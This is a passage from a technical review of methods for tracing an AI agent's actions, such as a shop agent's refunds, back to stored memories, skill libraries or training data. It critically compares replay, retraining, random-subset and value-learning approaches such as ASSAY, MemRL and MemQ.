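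Most replays also feed the saved text back to the model as a new prompt instead of restoring the model's exact internal state. This raised the rate of disagreement by a further 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between finding some effect and finding none, and few turned a helpful effect into a harmful one. The errors roughly cancelled out when averaged. A server setting that keeps the order of calculation fixed eliminated the disagreements.

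Matteson chose close decisions, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a clear-cut refund. He recommends running the unchanged version twice and reporting how often the results differ, which is still sensible for memory tests. If removing a memory changes the action no more often than that, the test has not shown that the memory had an effect.

### When the original situation has gone

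An engineer can find out whether a memory changed the decision to issue a refund even if the replay stops before the agent pays it. Finding out whether the memory improved the outcome is harder, because the customer has already received the refund and the engineer cannot observe how they would have responded to an offer of tracking information instead.

Long tasks cause problems even earlier, because if the agent looks up a different order when a memory is missing, the log may contain no result for that lookup. The engineer then needs a working copy of the shop's systems as they were at the time. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests alternative actions from a copy or reset of the original state, but notes that trying every alternative takes a lot of resources even when this is possible.

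A poor copy can also make every replay wrong in the same way. Suppose the copied database already marks the parcel as refunded. The agent would probably refuse to pay again with or without the memory, so the memory would seem to have no effect, and more replays would only make the engineer more confident in that wrong answer. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random variation but usually can't remove a consistent error, so the method requires the original state to be restored reliably.

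Physical actions are harder still to repeat. When Zhang and colleagues moved their test to a real two-armed robot, they could reproduce its saved commands exactly on a computer, but repeated physical runs from the same starting sequence did not always go in the same direction. Changing the random settings also altered the robot's commands almost nine times as much as swapping its memory. The robot selected the correct tray in only 6 of 32 attempts at the first task and made no clear selection in 19.

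## Separating the memory's influence from the trained model's own habits

The shop's agent may read about past refunds and then issue a new one that it would have issued anyway. If training has made the model tend to placate annoyed customers, an annoyed message may be enough to prompt a refund. A match between the memory and the action is especially weak evidence of the memory's influence when the agent wrote the memory itself. An agent inclined to give refunds will issue some before it has stored anything, record the well-rated ones, and retrieve those records when it issues the next. The new refund resembles the old ones because the same model produced them all.

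### No memory, an unrelated memory and the real memory

A removal test usually leaves out one memory at a time. To find the model's own habit, an engineer has to take out the whole memory and run the same decision many times. A third condition, with unrelated episodes of the same total length, makes the comparison more informative. The figures here are invented:

| Memory in the prompt | Probability of a refund |
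|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Unrelated episodes | 0.38 |
| The real refund episodes | 0.80 |

Without any episodes in the prompt, the probability is 0.30, which reflects the model's own habit in this situation. Adding unrelated episodes raises it by 0.08, which measures the effect of having any past cases in the prompt. Replacing them with the real episodes adds another 0.42, which measures the effect of their content. A shop deciding whether to switch the memory off would care about the total effect, 0.50.

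Without the unrelated episodes, an engineer might credit the memory's content with an effect that meaningless symbols could also have had, as in the test by Zhao and colleagues. They kept the language model's weights fixed throughout, which the comparison requires because different weights could mean a different habit.

The unrelated episodes should have the same layout and position as the real ones, and similar scores. Even episodes about forgotten passwords may encourage refunds if each ends with the agent giving the customer what they asked for. It would be safer to try several unrelated sets and see whether the results agree.

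These probabilities give a range for the chance that the memory caused a particular refund, but they don't settle whether it did. Imagine 100 pairs of replays, each with one replay that has the real memory and one that doesn't, both using the same random draws. The agent issues 80 refunds with the memory and 30 without it. At most 30 of the 80 would have happened anyway, so at least 50 needed the memory. The agent refused in only 20 of the replays with the memory, so at least 10 of the 30 refunds without it are in pairs where the agent also issued a refund with it. At most 70 of the 80 therefore needed the memory. The chance that a given refund needed it is between 62.5% and 87.5%.

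The engineer also has to decide from what point in the conversation to remove the memory. Suppose the agent read the refund episodes at the start of a conversation, promised the customer a refund, and issued it three messages later. If the replay removes the episodes only from the last step, the promise is still in the prompt and the agent will probably keep it. The refund will then look like the model's own habit, even though the memory led to the promise. Starting the replay before the agent read the episodes avoids this, but someone then has to simulate the customer's replies.

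### When a memory works only because of the training

Even a careful comparison can't divide responsibility neatly between the memory and the weights. Suppose the shop tries the same episodes with two models, only one of which has learned in training to follow examples in its prompt:

| Model | No memory | Refund episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Follows examples | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Largely ignores examples | 0.30 | 0.35 |

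The episodes add 0.50 with one model and 0.05 with the other. The difference of 0.45 is an interaction, an effect that needs both the episodes and the training, so it would be wrong to assign it to either alone. "The memory caused the refund" and "the training caused the refund" can both be true, since changing either would usually have prevented the refund. Deleting the episodes is much easier than retraining the model.

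It is hard to find two models that differ only in how readily they follow examples, but an engineer can still compare the models the shop might use. The results for one model may not hold for its replacement, so the shop should repeat its memory tests after an upgrade. An episode that had no effect on the old model could influence the new one, even if nobody has edited it.

### Retraining a policy without some of its experience

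The no-memory comparison doesn't capture the full influence of past conversations if the shop has also trained the model on them, because emptying the memory store doesn't undo that training. To test what a past conversation contributed, an engineer would have to retrain the model without it.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, developed a version of this test for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns entirely from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, much like an episode in a memory store. Ideally, the test would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes a particular action. Trying every possible set would take far too much training, so the method works with groups:

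1. **Encode.** A neural network reads each trajectory and produces a vector for every observation, action and reward. Their average represents the whole trajectory.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups similar vectors and chooses the number of groups.
3. **Summarise the data.** The method combines the trajectory vectors into one vector $\bar d$ for the full collection and one vector $\bar d_j$ for the collection without each cluster $j$.
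4. **Retrain.** For each cluster, it trains a new policy $\pi_j$ on everything else, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as the original policy $\pi$.
5. **Compare.** In the situation $s$ that needs explaining, it finds the new policies whose actions differ most from the original action. If several tie, it picks the one whose training data changed least, and attributes the action to the cluster missing from that policy's data.

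The last step is:

$$K = \arg\max_j\ \text{dist}\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c^{*} = \arg\min_{j \in K} W(\bar d, \bar d_j)$$

$K$ is the set of tied clusters, $W$ is a distance between the data summaries, and $c^{*}$ is the cluster that gets the attribution.

In a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava, the collection contained 60 trajectories in 10 clusters. Removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of situations. The method traced one move to the right partly to trajectories far from the agent's position, which an engineer who looked only for nearby examples would miss. Such distant influence is plausible because a policy can learn the value of a route from what happened much further along it.

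The results for Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, are much less convincing. Removing any one of the eight clusters changed the action in 90% to 94% of situations. Because every new policy disagrees with the original almost everywhere, a disagreement is poor evidence about the removed cluster. Many policies will tie, so the attribution then depends on the distance between the data summaries. The two clusters whose removal changed the summary least received 57% of the attributions.

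Deshmukh and colleagues also trained Seaquest agents with a second learning algorithm, found similar attributions, and took this as a sign of reliability. But the data summaries were the same for both algorithms, so the rule for breaking ties would have favoured the same clusters. The published rates of changed actions are also identical for the two algorithms to four decimal places in all eight clusters, which looks like a copying error.

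### The attempts to reproduce it

Two groups repeated the work in 2024. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tested four of the original claims across five environments. They found partial support for three: that policies trained on fewer trajectories have a lower estimated value at the start of a task, that trajectories in the same cluster share a recognisable behaviour, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. They could not support the fourth claim, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision.

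The 2023 paper's own figures already gave reason to doubt its claim that the original policy, trained on all the data, matched or beat the retrained ones in value. Two of the eight retrained policies in Seaquest had higher estimated values than the original, as did three of the ten for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

The original human evaluation had ten participants who knew the grid world well. They chose the method's trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered this evidence too limited to support the claim. Even a clear result would have shown only that the explanations seemed reasonable to the participants, who could not check what had influenced the policy.

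Across five training runs with different random seeds, one cluster received a share of 0.50 ± 0.24 of the attributions. This variation matters for tracing an action because a single run could have made the cluster look dominant or fairly minor.

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They had the original code only for the grid world, so they rebuilt the Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments themselves. Their results supported the method's effectiveness, including when they clustered the trajectories differently, but people seemed to find its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

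Under either verdict, the method still shares a weakness with one-at-a-time removal tests. If two clusters both train the agent to issue refunds, a policy trained without one of them may still issue refunds. The method would then attribute the refund to a third cluster or find no good candidate.

### Tracing an action to a shorter behaviour

A long trajectory can contain several behaviours. A conversation might begin with an apology, continue with a search for the order and end with a refund, so tracing an action to the whole conversation doesn't show which part influenced it. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) first divides trajectories into shorter segments.

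Their method trains a network to predict future states from sequences of states and actions. The network must represent each moment with one of a limited set of codes, 16 in a grid world and 128 in the harder environments. The method then links the codes in a graph and splits it into clusters, each of which should correspond to a behaviour. In Seaquest, the behaviours included moving left, moving downwards and refilling the submarine's oxygen.

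For each behaviour $k$, the method trains a separate model to imitate the actions in those segments. It attributes a new action $a$ to the behaviour whose model makes the closest prediction $\hat a_k$. For actions made up of $d$ numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints, this is:

$$k^{*} = \arg\min_k \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(a_i - \hat a_{k,i}\big)^2$$

This method takes much less computation than retraining the policy for every cluster, but it only tests how closely the agent's action resembles each cluster's behaviour. Suppose the shop's records contain two behaviours that end in a refund: placating angry customers and correcting overcharges. The overcharge model might make the closest prediction even if the agent learned to issue this refund from the records of angry customers. The method doesn't check whether the agent would have acted differently without either behaviour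 in its training data.

Rishav and colleagues report high attribution accuracy, but they support this with examples and give no number. Some clusters were hard to interpret, and three of the ten in Seaquest had the same label, "exploration variety". The printed formula for the graph gives more weight to links between codes that are further apart, although the stated aim is to group similar codes. This may be a misprint, but anyone reusing the method should check the formula.

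In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) combined short segments with retraining. They studied simulated robots with two objectives, such as speed and saving energy. For each balance of the objectives, they recorded 25 runs of a trained expert, cut the runs into 20-step segments, and clustered the segments. They then trained a smaller stand-in policy on all the segments, and further policies on data that each time left out one cluster.

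With equal weight on speed and energy, leaving out one HalfCheetah cluster raised the speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813. In recordings from that cluster, the robot took small, slow hops. Leaving out a cluster of longer strides had the opposite effect. The recordings match the scores, which makes these attributions more believable than the scores alone would.

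The results for a swimming robot are harder to trust. The expert scored 130 for speed at the same setting, while the stand-in trained on all the data scored 100. Leaving out one cluster lowered the stand-in's score by 26, and leaving out another raised it by 26. Both changes are smaller than the 30-point gap between the stand-in and the expert it was supposed to represent. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the gap as a limitation. Their tables give a single value for each policy, with no measure of how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

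### Deleting a memory and retraining a model

When an engineer deletes a stored episode and reruns a decision, the model's weights stay the same, so the test is a direct intervention on the deployed agent. Retraining the model without the episode produces a different agent, whose behaviour depends on both the missing data and randomness in training.

Chance alone can make a group of episodes look influential. Suppose 80% of the models trained on the shop's records would refund a given parcel, whether or not the records include that group. If their random variations were independent, a model trained with the group and one trained without it would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Starting both from the same initial weights, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, removes only part of the variation. Leaving out data changes which examples the model sees at each step of training, and small early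 differences can grow.

The remedy is to train several models with the episodes and several without, then compare how often each group issues the refund. Training five models on the full data and five for each of ten clusters would take 55 runs, which is feasible for a grid world but too expensive for a large language model. The comparison would also measure the episodes' typical effect across the models that the training could have produced, and the deployed model may not be typical.

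Agents that keep learning while they act are even harder to trace, because leaving out an early episode would change what the agent did next and therefore what it recorded. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends data attribution to this kind of learning.

Some agents keep their episodes in memory and also train on them. Suppose that, without memory, the shop's model issues refunds 30% of the time before training on a year of conversations and 55% of the time afterward. Deleting every refund episode from memory would then lower the trained agent's refund rate only to 55%. If the shop keeps a copy of the earlier model, an engineer can run both versions without memory to measure how much the training as a whole changed the rate. The comparison won't show which conversations caused the change.

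## Measuring which skills in a library help or harm

A bad skill can harm a wide range of tasks because it gives instructions for many cases, whereas an episode describes only one. Suppose the shop's agent has a skill for calming upset customers that recommends a goodwill refund, and the agent refunds a customer for a late parcel. An engineer would want to know whether the skill led to the refund and whether the agent would do better without the skill. Unlike a source policy, a written skill has no predicted value attached, so answering either question requires repeated runs or someone's judgement of the recorded run.

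### From the library to the action

Some agents have the full text of every skill in their prompt. Others first see only each skill's name and a short description, then open the full file if the skill looks relevant. *SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the task begins, in which a separate agent searches the library and passes on a few skills with a short guide to using them.

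An agent may see a skill and go no further with it, so an engineer has to distinguish several cases:

| What happened | In the refund case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system listed the skill | The agent saw its name and description | The text of the prompt |
| The agent read it | The agent opened the full instructions | A record of the files it opened |
| The agent followed it | The agent apologised, then offered a refund, as the skill recommends | A comparison of its steps with the instructions |
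| The skill made a difference | Without the skill, the agent would not have issued the refund | Runs with and without the skill |

A skill can affect whether an agent succeeds even if the agent doesn't follow it. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to buy a coffee grinder small enough for a particular countertop. With no skills, the agent overlooked the size limit, and with its full library it failed again. It succeeded when the researchers hid two irrelevant skills, one of them for checking music playback on Spotify. This is a single example, but it shows why a list of the skills an agent followed may leave out one that distracted it.

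After each task, a language model in SkillsVote divides the run into subtasks, each with one objective, one main source of evidence about the result, and at most one skill. In the parcel case, finding the order and settling the complaint would probably be separate subtasks. For each subtask, the model records:

- whether the evidence of success comes from the software's response, depends on a person's preference, or is missing
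- whether a success came from following the skill, from the agent's own exploration, or from exploration after the agent had looked at an irrelevant skill
- which parts of the skill shaped the work, and whether the agent discovered anything worth reusing

With these labels, a success does not count in favor of every skill on the list. But the labels still depend on an interpretation of what happened, with no second run for comparison.

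Only successful subtasks that produced something reusable can change the library. This prevents edits to a skill because of an unrelated failure, such as a server outage, but a failure also cannot directly prompt an edit to the skill that caused it.

Liu and colleagues compared SkillsVote with a simpler system that used one prompt, without the labels, to turn each finished run into skills. They tested both on two sets of difficult programming and computing tasks with three models. SkillsVote's success rate was between 0 and 5.2 percentage points higher, so the labels seem to have helped, though unevenly.

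Choosing which skills to show the agent also mattered. On the 30 hardest computing tasks, when the agent was given the whole library it had built up, improvements on some tasks raised its average success by 3.3 points and declines on others lowered it by 6.7. When the separate agent chose the skills first, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points, so the average change was zero.

### Hiding random groups of skills

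Wang and colleagues measured such opposite effects for individual skills. Their method, ASSAY, gives the agent a random subset of its library, runs it on a set of held-out tasks, and repeats this with new subsets. Each skill has a 40% chance of being in any subset. The effect of skill $j$ on task $i$ is its success rate with the skill minus its success rate without it:

$$C_{j,i} = \frac{1}{n_j^{+}}\sum_{k:\,s_j \in m_k} o_k(i)\; -\; \frac{1}{n_j^{-}}\sum_{k:\,s_j \notin m_k} o_k(i)$$

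Here $m_k$ is the $k$th subset, and $o_k(i)$ is 1 if the agent completed the task with that subset and 0 otherwise. The numbers of subsets with and without the skill are $n_j^{+}$ and $n_j^{-}$. Suppose the refund skill is in 5 of 12 subsets. If the agent handles a late-parcel complaint correctly in 1 of those 5 runs and in 5 of the other 7, the estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.71 = −0.51.

Every run provides information about every skill, so far fewer runs are needed. Wang and colleagues used 12 subsets and 15 tasks, or 180 runs for each model. GPT-5.1's library had 103 skills, so removing them one at a time would have taken 1,545 runs, even with only one run per skill and task.

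Random subsets also help with duplicates. If the refund episodes A and B from the earlier example were skills, removing A from the full set would lower the probability of a refund by only 0.02. But B would be missing from 60% of ASSAY's subsets, and in those, removing A would lower the probability by 0.56. A's average effect would be 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.34. This average shows that A can cause refunds, but it poorly predicts what would happen if the shop deleted A and kept B.

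### How far to trust the estimates

Twelve subsets leave a lot of noise in each estimate. With 5 runs on one side and 7 on the other, the standard deviation can be as high as:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{7}} = 0.29$$

Even the apparently large effect of −0.51 is less than two standard deviations from zero. Wang and colleagues calculated how often a test would detect a true effect of 0.30 on one task:

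| Subsets | Runs for 15 tasks | Standard deviation | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 180 | 0.29 | 38.5% |
| 20 | 300 | 0.23 | 59.5% |
| 30 | 450 | 0.18 | 80.0% |
| 50 | 750 | 0.14 | 98.0% |

This weakens the paper's most striking claim, that over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills help on some tasks and harm on others. A skill counted as doing both if its highest and lowest estimates across the 15 tasks differed by at least 0.40. But the paper's own check showed that almost every skill with no effect would meet this threshold by chance. One rule, to check the response after each action that changes something, had estimates from −0.23 to +0.71. The positive estimate is fairly good evidence of a benefit, but the negative one could easily be noise.

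When a new task arrives, ASSAY reduces the noise by averaging each skill's effects on the 8 most similar of the original 15 tasks, giving more weight to the closest ones. Wang and colleagues put the remaining standard deviation at about 0.10. They seem to treat the errors on different tasks as independent, although all the tasks used the same 12 subsets.

They also report that 97.2% of the decisions to hide a skill were stable when they resampled the results. But resampled estimates tend to centre on the original one, so most decisions would look stable whether or not they were right. Only 4.2% of the decisions passed a stricter test based on a 95% confidence interval.

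### Splitting, retiring, merging and hiding

ASSAY uses the estimates to change the library in four ways:

1. It splits a skill whose effects on different tasks are at least 0.40 apart. A language model rewrites the skill as two versions with different conditions, and ASSAY keeps them only if the agent does at least as well as before on the 15 tasks.
2. It retires a skill whose average effect is close to zero, between −0.10 and 0.10.
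3. It merges skills with nearly the same meaning by keeping the one with the highest average effect.
4. For each new task, it hides any skill with a predicted effect below −0.10. If fewer than 30 skills would remain, it shows the whole library instead.

One of the 13 skills it split for GPT-5.1 required the agent to look through every page of results. The new versions require this when the agent is comparing products, but not when it is buying a specific item it already knows about. The shop could similarly split its refund skill into one version for lost parcels and another for late ones.

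The retirement rule looks risky as written. ASSAY considers at most 15 skills for splitting, so a skill that helps greatly on some tasks and harms on others could be left unsplit and then retired because its average effect is near zero. Elsewhere the paper says retirement is for skills with small effects on every task, which would be safer.

The results on complete tasks are more convincing than the individual estimates. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% of the harder tasks without skills, 49.9% with an unmeasured library and 66.4% with ASSAY. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 47.0%, 63.1% and 69.3%. GPT-5.4, which already completed 81.1% without skills, rose to 85.4%. (The paper's breakdown by difficulty contains an error, because GPT-5.1's overall 66.4% is lower than its listed rate at every level of difficulty.)

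Some of the improvement came from five instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, not from measurement. On the easier set of tasks, those instructions raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 61.9% to 67.9%. Restructuring the library brought it to 69.9%, and hiding the lowest-scoring skills for each task brought it to 77.4%. When the researchers hid the highest-scoring skills instead, performance fell by 4.7 points. Hiding skills shortened the prompt in both cases, so this is good evidence that the scores contain real information.

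Five of the seven models improved at customer service in a simulated shop, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. GPT-4.1's score rose from 68.0% to 73.9%.

### Asking a language model what went wrong

Having a language model read a failed run and judge what caused the failure takes much less compute. *DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that uses websites. The agent has reasoning skills, which are written advice, and interaction skills, which are programs that operate a page. After a failure, the model judges whether the same plan could have succeeded with different actions on the page. If so, it labels the failure an interaction error and writes a new program. Otherwise, it labels the failure a reasoning error and writes new advice.

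The researchers compared these labels with human ones on 81 failures. The model's labels matched the human ones in 69.1% of cases, including 36 of the 47 reasoning errors and 20 of the 34 interaction errors. Labelling every failure a reasoning error would have matched 58.0%. Some of the model's mistakes were understandable. For instance, when a pop-up blocked the page, the agent might try increasingly odd actions, and the model would then label the failure a reasoning error.

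This agreement concerns only the type of failure. Even a correct label wouldn't show which of several reasoning skills misled the agent, or whether any did.

The label does affect what the agent learns, though. Liu and colleagues built skills from the failures using different labels and measured success on 150 tasks:

| Labels used | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 54.0% | 81 |
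| Language model | 49.3% | 74 |
| Random | 46.7% | 70 |
| None (no skills from failures) | 46.0% | 69 |
| The model's labels, reversed | 44.7% | 67 |

The results fall in the order expected if accurate labels help. But with the model's labels, the agent completed only five more tasks than with no skills, and two fewer when the labels were reversed. Differences that small could be due to chance. The 81 failures also appear to come from the same 150 tasks, so part of the gain may come from attempting familiar problems a second time. The human labels provide the clearest evidence, since the agent completed 12 more tasks with them than with no skills.

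DRIVE can judge an interaction skill's failure more reliably than a reasoning skill's, because an interaction skill is a program and its failure leaves local evidence, such as a button it cannot find or a page that does not change after a click. DRIVE can then repair that part of the program. A reasoning skill is advice, and bad advice rarely leaves such evidence, so DRIVE scores it mainly by how often tasks succeed when the agent uses it. DRIVE treats this score as a weak signal, since success may have depended on something else.

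A model that reads one run can explain what happened in it, such as a pop-up blocking a form, which an average from ASSAY cannot do. However, one run isn't enough to show that a skill usually helps with exchanges but harms simple cancellations. The shop might use a model's reading to choose which skills to investigate, then compare runs with and without those skills to decide what to change.

### Credit for being present

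Scoring skills by the success of the runs they appear in can make a harmful skill look useful. Stored episodes have the same problem. Suppose the shop's agent handles 80% of complaints correctly, but would handle 90% correctly without its refund skill. If the skill is in every prompt, it will appear in four times as many successes as failures.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, tested whether comparing runs avoids this mistake. They studied teams of two agents, one of which searched for evidence while the other answered the question. An earlier method, MASkills, has a language model act as a critic that judges each run separately. Their own method, GRSE, runs the same question four times with the same skills and has the critic compare all four. It also gives the critic each run's relative score:

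$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for run $g$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If one run earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful run scores 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. In one example, the answering agent replied "not mentioned" in three of the four runs. This was a sensible response to the evidence it received, although it made the agent seem at fault. The successful run differed because the other agent used better search terms.

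For the main test, the researchers planted harmful and irrelevant skills among helpful ones and didn't tell the critic which were which. The table shows the utility that each method assigned after the first round of training, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Planted skill | Kind | MASkills | GRSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the messages around a match | Helpful | +0.03 | +0.18 |
| Search only the latest conversation | Harmful | +0.07 | −0.12 |
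| Solve equations | Irrelevant | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Keep the answer faithful to the evidence | Helpful | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Answer in complete sentences | Harmful | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Answer only in the exact words of the evidence | Harmful | +0.04 | −0.19 |

MASkills gave two of the three harmful skills a positive score. Its score for the last one rose to 0.12 by the third round, when GRSE removed that skill. The team's answers initially scored 60.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. After training, they scored 66.9 with GRSE and 58.4 with MASkills. They scored 66.7 with a library of only the helpful skills.

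Ma and colleagues think MASkills credited the last skill for successes in which it was merely present. This explanation fits the rising score, but they inferred it from the result. They ran each method only once, and the helpful skills came from a library GRSE had produced, which may have given GRSE an advantage. GRSE also used four times as many runs per question, so the test can't separate the benefit of comparing runs from the benefit of having more of them.

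A more basic limit is that all four runs have the same skills available. The critic can detect that the team failed when an agent applied the exact-words rule and succeeded when it ignored the rule, but unlike ASSAY, it can't observe what happens when the rule is absent. If a harmful skill spoiled all four runs in the same way, the critic would have no successful run to compare them with.

Both methods test an agent's edited library on separate questions and reject it if the score falls by more than a small margin, which was two points in this experiment. But this tests all the edits together, and small losses can build up over five rounds.

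In ordinary tests that began with empty libraries, GRSE's advantage was smaller and less consistent. With one model, GRSE averaged 83.7 on questions that required combining several facts, compared with 80.6 for MASkills. With another model, the scores were 82.8 and 82.3. With both models, MASkills did better on open-ended questions about long conversations.

### When finer attribution is worth its cost

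The value of finer attribution depends on the decision it informs. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on AppWorld's easier tasks, splitting, retiring and merging skills added 2.0 points, while hiding skills for each task added 7.5. A single overall score could be enough to decide correctly whether to keep a skill in the library, without identifying the tasks on which it may need to be hidden.

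GRSE used about 1.6 to 3 times as many tokens as MASkills to run the agents during training. In one test on conversation questions, cutting GRSE from four runs per question to one lowered the average score by 0.8 points. That is a small benefit from the extra runs, although the planted-skill test suggests a larger one when a library already contains bad advice.

The shop should start by running the agent without its library. If the agent does just as well, the shop has little reason to work out how much each skill contributes. If the library helps overall, rough scores may be enough to remove unneeded skills. More careful tests make sense for skills that appear in many prompts, that seem to help with some requests and harm others, or that can cause costly mistakes.

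The tests may cost little compared with those mistakes. If each run cost £0.20, ASSAY's 180 runs would cost £36 and the more reliable 750 runs would cost £150. Seven wrongful refunds of £24 each would cost £168. The shop would have to repeat the test for each new model, as Wang and colleagues did.

If only the refund skill is in doubt, testing it directly is more efficient. The shop could handle one type of complaint 50 times with the skill and 50 times without it, and estimate the skill's effect on that complaint with a standard error of at most 0.10. That estimate would be far more precise than the one from ASSAY's 180 runs, but the shop would learn nothing about the other skills in the library.

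## Updating a memory's value from the outcomes it accompanies

Removal tests need extra runs for every memory they examine. An agent can instead score memories during its normal tasks, raising the stored utility of each memory in its prompt when a task goes well and lowering it when the task goes badly. These scores help agents choose what to retrieve, but a memory, like a skill, can earn a high score just by being in the prompt when tasks succeed.

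### How MemRL learns what to retrieve

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, describe an agent that stores each past request with a record of what it did and a stored utility. For a new request, it does the following:

1. It finds stored requests that are similar enough to the new one. If there are none, the model acts without memory.
2. It ranks these candidates by $(1-w)\cdot\text{similarity} + w\cdot Q$, after putting both quantities on a common scale.
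3. The model reads the top few and acts.
4. The agent receives a reward $r$ and updates every memory that was in the prompt:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

5. A language model summarises the new episode, and the agent stores it with a standard starting value.

Suppose the shop's agent deals with a late parcel after reading three episodes: one about looking up a parcel ($Q$ = 0.80), one about a refund (0.60) and one about apologising at length (0.40). The customer is satisfied, so the reward is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the new values are 0.84, 0.68 and 0.52. The apology episode gains the most because its value was furthest from 1. It would have gained just as much if it had had no effect on what the agent did.

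MemRL did better than MemP, a system that stores procedures from past tasks but doesn't learn a value for each. Across tests of programming, household tasks, computer operations and difficult exam questions, its cumulative success rate was 3.8 percentage points higher on average. That rate counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds on any of several passes, so an agent can also raise it by trying different approaches. When the researchers froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks, MemRL led by an average of 2.8 points.

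Value scores may matter less in a store with few bad entries. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared rules for choosing which entries to delete from a full store, using features that included an entry's later usefulness. On ordinary household tasks, having a memory clearly helped, but the differences between the rules were within the margin of error. This doesn't contradict MemRL's results, which concern retrieval rather than deletion.

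### Passing value back to earlier memories

MemRL updates the values of only the memories in the current prompt. If an old episode helped the agent write a good general rule, the episode gets no credit when the rule later succeeds without the episode in the prompt.

Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, use a provenance graph to pass some of the credit back. When the agent finishes a task and writes a new memory, the graph links it to every memory that was in the prompt. The update for a retrieved memory $m$ starts from this error:

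$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m)$$

The middle term gives $m$ some credit for the new memory, which may be useful later. The new memory starts with the average value of its parents. The update then travels backwards through the graph, and an ancestor $d$ links away from $m$ receives:

$$\Delta Q = \alpha\,(\gamma\lambda)^d\,\delta$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the credit fades. Suppose episode A was in the prompt when the agent wrote B, and B was there when it wrote C. The agent now succeeds with only C in its prompt. If C has a value of 0.5, the new memory of this success also starts at 0.5. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, $\lambda$ = 0.8 and $\alpha$ = 0.2, the error is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. C's value rises by 0.15, B's by 0.06 and A's by 0.024. In a larger graph, the software averages the updates that reach the same memory by different paths and limits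 their size.

On five sets of interactive, programming and computer tasks, MemQ's average success rate on new tasks was 2.53 points higher than the best competing method's. Its success rate at the end of learning was 4.23 points higher, and its cumulative success rate was 2.13 points higher. Tests on three of these sets also supported passing credit back more than one step. MemQ had fewer opportunities on multiple-choice questions because they involve less procedure to reuse.

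Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the links record exposure, meaning which memories were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one. If the apology episode happened to be in the prompt when the agent wrote a useful rule about tracking parcels, it will get some of the credit for that rule's later successes. MemQ can therefore credit a helpful ancestor that MemRL would miss, but it can also give undeserved credit to memories that weren't in the prompt for the successful task.

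### The memory-reward trap

If the language model and the mix of tasks stay the same, the expected value of a memory's $Q$ under MemRL's rule approaches the average reward on the tasks where the agent uses that memory. This average measures the memory's association with reward rather than its effect alone, because it also depends on which tasks those are and what else is in the prompt.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, separate these influences by comparing the average with what would happen under an intervention, in which someone puts the memory into the prompt or keeps it out, whatever the retrieval system would have done. The mix of tasks and the rest of the prompt stay fixed. The last column gives invented values for the apology episode:

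| Symbol | Meaning | Apology episode |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Average reward when the agent retrieves the memory | 0.75 |
| $v^1$ | Expected reward if someone puts the memory in | 0.55 |
| $v^0$ | Expected reward if someone keeps it out | 0.60 |
| $\theta = v^1 - v^0$ | The memory's marginal contribution | −0.05 |
| $a = \mu - v^1$ | Bias from the circumstances of retrieval | 0.20 |

The episode lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, yet the agent succeeds 75% of the time when the episode is present, compared with 60% under a policy that always leaves it out. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. It occurs when a memory's contribution is zero or negative ($\theta \leq 0$) but its average reward is above the baseline ($\mu > v^0$), which gives the agent a reason to keep retrieving it.

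A bias this large can arise quite easily. Suppose half of the shop's complaints are easy and half are hard, but the apology episode resembles the easy ones, so 90% of its retrievals are for those:

| Complaint | Share of all complaints | Share of the episode's retrievals | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

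The episode does harm in both rows, but its average reward is still 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75 because the agent mostly retrieves it for complaints that would have gone well anyway. An irrelevant episode can also get a high average if it usually appears alongside good tracking instructions, since it will accompany the successes that the instructions produce. Both problems can occur even when every rating is accurate.

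### Why more data does not remove the bias

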